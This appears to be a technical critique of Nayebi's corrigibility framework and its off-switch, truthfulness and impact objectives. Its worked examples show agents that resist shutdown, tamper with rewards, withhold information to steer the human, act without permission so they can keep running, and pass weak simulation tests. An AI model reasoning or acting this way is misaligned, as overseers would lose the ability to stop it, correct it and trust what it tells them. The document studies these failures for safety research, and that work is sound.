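Both indifference methods assume that an agent with no motive to influence the human will leave her informed enough to be vigilant. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, causal indifference gives the agent no reason to inform her properly. The CIRL result assumes that the agent has seen everything the human has seen, so it excludes cases where she knows something the agent doesn't.

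Carey and Everitt propose constrained optimisation, which maximises any reward subject to the three conditions. It works by definition if some policy satisfies them. But designers need the human's true utility function to check vigilance or caution, and if they had it, they could have the agent maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the definition as a target for other methods to approximate. They suggest, for example, having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or using interpretability tools to detect lies.

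### Nayebi's case against a single reward

Nayebi's agent is meant to satisfy the five requirements of Soares and colleagues without knowing the human's utility function. The case for it starts with an impossibility result. Consider any POMDP with three added features:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine reward;
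- some catastrophic states in which the reward is nevertheless positive.

An agent that maximises its discounted reward avoids shutdown whenever it expects a positive total from continuing. It also tampers whenever it can. If genuine rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10 in total without tampering, but more than 20 by tampering. If a large reward lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent passes through that state to reach it. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five requirements in every such environment.

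The conclusion follows, but largely because the assumptions fix the rewards in advance. Being off always gives the agent zero reward, and tampering gives it more of what it maximises. Nayebi's agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five objectives. An agent that could replace that sum with a large constant, and valued the constant, would also tamper. Nayebi's games score the agent with fixed formulas that it can't overwrite, and this contributes at least as much as the ranking to avoiding the impossibility result.

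### The five objectives and their weights

Nayebi adapts the one-round game of Garber and colleagues by letting the agent send a message with its move. In the formulas below, b′ is the agent's belief after its move and the human's reply, and b₀ is the belief it would have reached by doing nothing in that round. The function w(S) is 1 if the off switch works in state S and 0 if it doesn't, and v₁ to vₖ are auxiliary functions with values between 0 and 1.

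| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off |
| U₂, access to the switch | −\|E[w] under b₀ − E[w] under b′\| |
| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | −(1/k) Σᵢ \|E[vᵢ] under b₀ − E[vᵢ] under b′\| |
| U₅, the task | The payoff from the action if it goes through, or from shutdown if it doesn't |

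The agent maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights that decrease from first to last. Let B be the largest possible size of the task payoff, and c the smallest impact penalty above zero. The weights must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

These gaps are meant to make the sum behave like a lexicographic ranking, in which a lower objective matters only when the higher ones are tied. For example, if B = 10 and c = 0.1, weights of 340, 230, 220, 210 and 1 work.

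The third condition can be demanding because an agent whose beliefs shift slightly may incur a very small penalty. If c is 0.001, α₄ has to be more than 20,000 times α₅. The February 2026 version of the paper suggests rounding the penalty to fixed steps to avoid this.

### Why the agent always waits

Nayebi's one-round theorem states that, under these conditions, every optimal policy waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth, has no impact, and otherwise pursues the task. To prove that the agent waits, Nayebi takes any policy that sometimes acts or switches itself off, and replaces those moves with waiting. Deference rises by 2α₁. At worst, truthfulness falls by 2α₃, low impact by α₄, and the task by 2Bα₅. With the weights above, the net change is at least 680 − 440 − 210 − 20 = 10, so waiting is always better.

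This step doesn't depend on what the agent knows, what the human sees or how well she decides. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi emphasised that waiting is optimal whatever the human's policy. Overman and Bayati similarly present the design as not requiring uncertainty about human preferences. The reversals that Garber and colleagues found, in which the agent asks a better-informed human fewer questions, can't occur here.

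The result is robust because the objective directly rewards waiting. That makes the theorem less surprising, but rewarding waiting is a reasonable design if obedience matters more than the task. It can lower the agent's payoff, however. In File Deletion, the agent gets 1 if it waits in silence, while the best silent policy gets 7/4. The agent gets 2 if it reports which code it has, so the value of the design depends heavily on what the agent chooses to say.

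### Truth and silence

Nayebi counts a message as true if it fits both the actual hidden state and what the agent has observed, so an honest agent can lose points for a mistake. Suppose the disk agent's search has reported a backup, which leaves a 1 in 17 chance that there isn't one. Saying "there is a backup" lowers the agent's expected truthfulness score by 2/17, which at a weight of 220 is about 26. The task payoff varies by at most 20, so it can never make up for that loss. The agent would do better to say nothing, or to say "my search reported a backup", which is true whether or not the backup exists. The design works well only if the agent can describe its evidence in the language it has.

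For the agent to learn this objective, someone also has to score the messages. The scorer needs to know the hidden state to judge claims about the world, and to see what the agent saw to judge claims about the evidence. Otherwise training rewards statements that look true to her, which is the problem Lang and colleagues identified in training on human feedback.

An agent that says nothing gets the full +1 because it has said nothing false. Nayebi acknowledges in the appendix that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the impact penalty to block statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. But that penalty compares averages over the agent's beliefs, so it can miss a change altogether, as with the valve behind the panel.

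The impact penalty also creates a problem that the proof doesn't rule out, because it makes the agent prefer that the human refuse approval. Once the agent always waits, it can affect the world only by getting her approval, and low impact outranks the task.

In this version of the disk job, erasing an only copy carries a loss of 50, and erasing a disk changes one of ten auxiliary functions from 1 to 0. The agent knows there is a backup. If it tells her, she allows the job, and the agent's total is 340 + 220 − 21 + 10 = 549. If it always stays silent about disks, she values the job at −2 and presses stop, and the agent's total is 340 + 220 = 560. The agent therefore doesn't mention the backup, and a useful job never runs. This looks like an incentive to cause a button press, which the five requirements forbid.

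A designer could avoid this by choosing auxiliary functions that the job doesn't affect. Nayebi's named examples, which concern access to the switch and the agent's own values, would work. But then the penalty wouldn't protect the disk either. The agent does behave well when the disk holds the only copy of its data, because low impact and the task both favour a warning.

### A switch that passed every test

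In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, the objective for access to the switch, U₂, had no effect. Nayebi defined the "off" states as all the states that can follow either the agent switching itself off or the human ordering it off while it waits. The switch counted as working if the human's order led to one of these states, which it always did by definition. Even if someone had cut the wire and the agent kept running after the order, the resulting state would have counted as "off". The test was therefore true in every state, and U₂ was always 0.

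In the February 2026 version, Nayebi corrects this by giving each state a separate label for whether the agent is on or off. The switch counts as working only if an order leads to a state labelled "off". This test can fail, so U₂ can detect an agent that breaks its switch.

The formula still measures only change from what would happen if the agent did nothing. If the switch was already broken before the round began, the agent loses no points for leaving it broken but does lose points for repairing it, because the formula penalises any difference, in either direction. Under the informal criteria of Soares and colleagues, the agent should repair the switch.

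The correction also reveals an assumption in the argument that the human benefits. Nayebi argues that an agent that waits and tells the truth is obedient in Carey and Everitt's sense. This followed automatically from the old definition, but under the new one an agent can wait, receive an order to stop, and keep running because the switch doesn't work. The task formula doesn't account for this failure, since it awards the shutdown payoff as soon as the human gives the order. The guarantee therefore also requires that the switch works at the start and that nothing the human approves breaks it.

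### Corrigible but harmful

Even with a working switch, waiting for the overseer's decision doesn't ensure a good outcome. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent using two small examples. In the first, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The agent waits and tells the truth, and the overseer gets −2. In the second, an action is always worth some small positive amount, and the agent disables the switch and acts at once. The overseer benefits, although the agent has violated nearly every corrigibility requirement.

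The first example also violates caution, because shutdown does harm. A simpler version would make shutdown worth 0. An overseer who approved everything would still get −2, so the only fault would be her lack of vigilance.

Nayebi guarantees a benefit by adding vigilance and caution as assumptions and applying Carey and Everitt's theorem. Vigilance requires the human to stop the agent whenever shutdown is better given her observation, the agent's message and its decision to wait. She must interpret this evidence using the agent's actual policy, so if the agent has stayed silent, she needs to know when it would have spoken. This assumption includes most of what the original off-switch game assumed about the human, although Nayebi describes it as mild.

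### Learned objectives

Nobody can write these five objectives down exactly for a real system, so Nayebi also considers an agent that learns them. The margins by which the weights satisfy the conditions are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

Let e_model be the largest error in the learned total, and e_plan the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best one. In one round, the probability that the agent fails to wait, lies or has an impact is at most

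(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (e_plan + 4e_model)

With the weights above, the margins are 10, 210 and 1, and the first factor is about 1.1. To keep the bound below 10% with perfect planning, the learned total must be within about 0.023 of the true total, on a scale where waiting instead of acting is worth 680. Larger gaps between the weights widen the margins, but they also magnify errors in learning the higher objectives.

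The abstract describes this as a result for objectives "learned to mean-squared error ε", but the theorem requires the error to be small in *every* possible history, including the hidden state. A system can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in rare situations that its evaluators never saw, which may be when people most need to shut it down.

### Many rounds

Nayebi's last main theorem extends the guarantee to T rounds, including agents that create copies of themselves with the same objectives. The agent maximises the discounted sum of its weighted total in each round, and the probability of any failure is at most

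(e_plan + 4e_model/(1 − γ)) × Σⱼ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Every margin must exceed ε₀ = 2γM/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest possible total for one round.

This condition exists because an agent that gets points for waiting has a reason to stay on so that it can wait again. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the agent gets nothing for deference once it is off. With the weights above, waiting in every later round of a long run is worth 3,060 in total. Acting without permission now lowers its score on deference, the switch and impact by at most 680 + 230 + 210 = 1,120. If the human would leave it running afterwards, and the task payoffs are about equal, the agent scores higher by acting without permission whenever it thinks that asking has more than a 37% chance of leading to shutdown.

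The theorem rules this out by making the future count for very little. According to the appendix to the first version, suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 if c is as large as possible. That calculation leaves out that raising α₄ forces up the three weights above it. With this included, all the conditions can hold only if γ is below 1/11, so a reward one round away must count for less than one-eleventh as much as a reward now. If c is 0.1, the limit on γ is about 0.011. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping the whole total would also shrink the margins.

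An agent that judged the first four objectives one round at a time would have no such incentive to survive, and could still plan ahead for the task. This design seems more promising, but the agent in the theorem instead maximises the discounted sum of all five objectives.

The bound is proportional to the errors, but its last factor also grows exponentially with the number of rounds, T. With γ = 1/12, that factor is 22,621 after five rounds. Late failures barely affect a heavily discounted total, so an agent can plan almost perfectly as measured by that total and still misbehave in the fifth round. If the agent makes no errors, the bound is zero for any number of rounds.

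Two further parts of the theorem are weaker than they seem. One bounds a measure of lost control that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent commits none of the failures, the probability that this measure ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and T = 10, the bound is 98.8%, so it rules out almost nothing.

The other part concerns the human's benefit over many rounds. Its bound is useful only if her worst expected payoff in a safe round is at least B, the highest payoff possible in any round. Every safe round must therefore have the maximum expected payoff, and even then the bound allows no error. The one-round version is much less demanding. If B is 10 and her average payoff when the agent behaves safely is 2, she still benefits as long as e_plan + 4e_model is below about 0.15.

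Nayebi has become more cautious about applying the results. Nayebi called the framework "implementable" in the first abstract but dropped the word in the November 2025 revision. The published version states that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models and suggests using it as a guide to what developers should try to measure.

### Checking an agent that someone has altered

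All these guarantees assume the agent still has the five objectives. Nayebi proves that if an attacker may have changed them, no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a program could also decide whether any given program ever stops running, which Turing showed is impossible.

Nayebi therefore proposes checking agents by simulating them repeatedly over a limited number of steps. The formal definition of "safe" requires the probability of a violation within those steps to be zero. But the test in the first version's proof passes an agent if its estimated violation rate is below one in four, so an agent that commits a violation in one run in ten would usually pass. More runs and a stricter threshold would help, though no finite number of runs can rule out a very small probability of violation.

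Simulation has an advantage over supervising a deployed agent because the tester controls the simulated world, so she can see the hidden state and check directly whether the agent lied or the switch worked. The results apply to the real world only if the simulation matches it and the agent behaves the same way in both.
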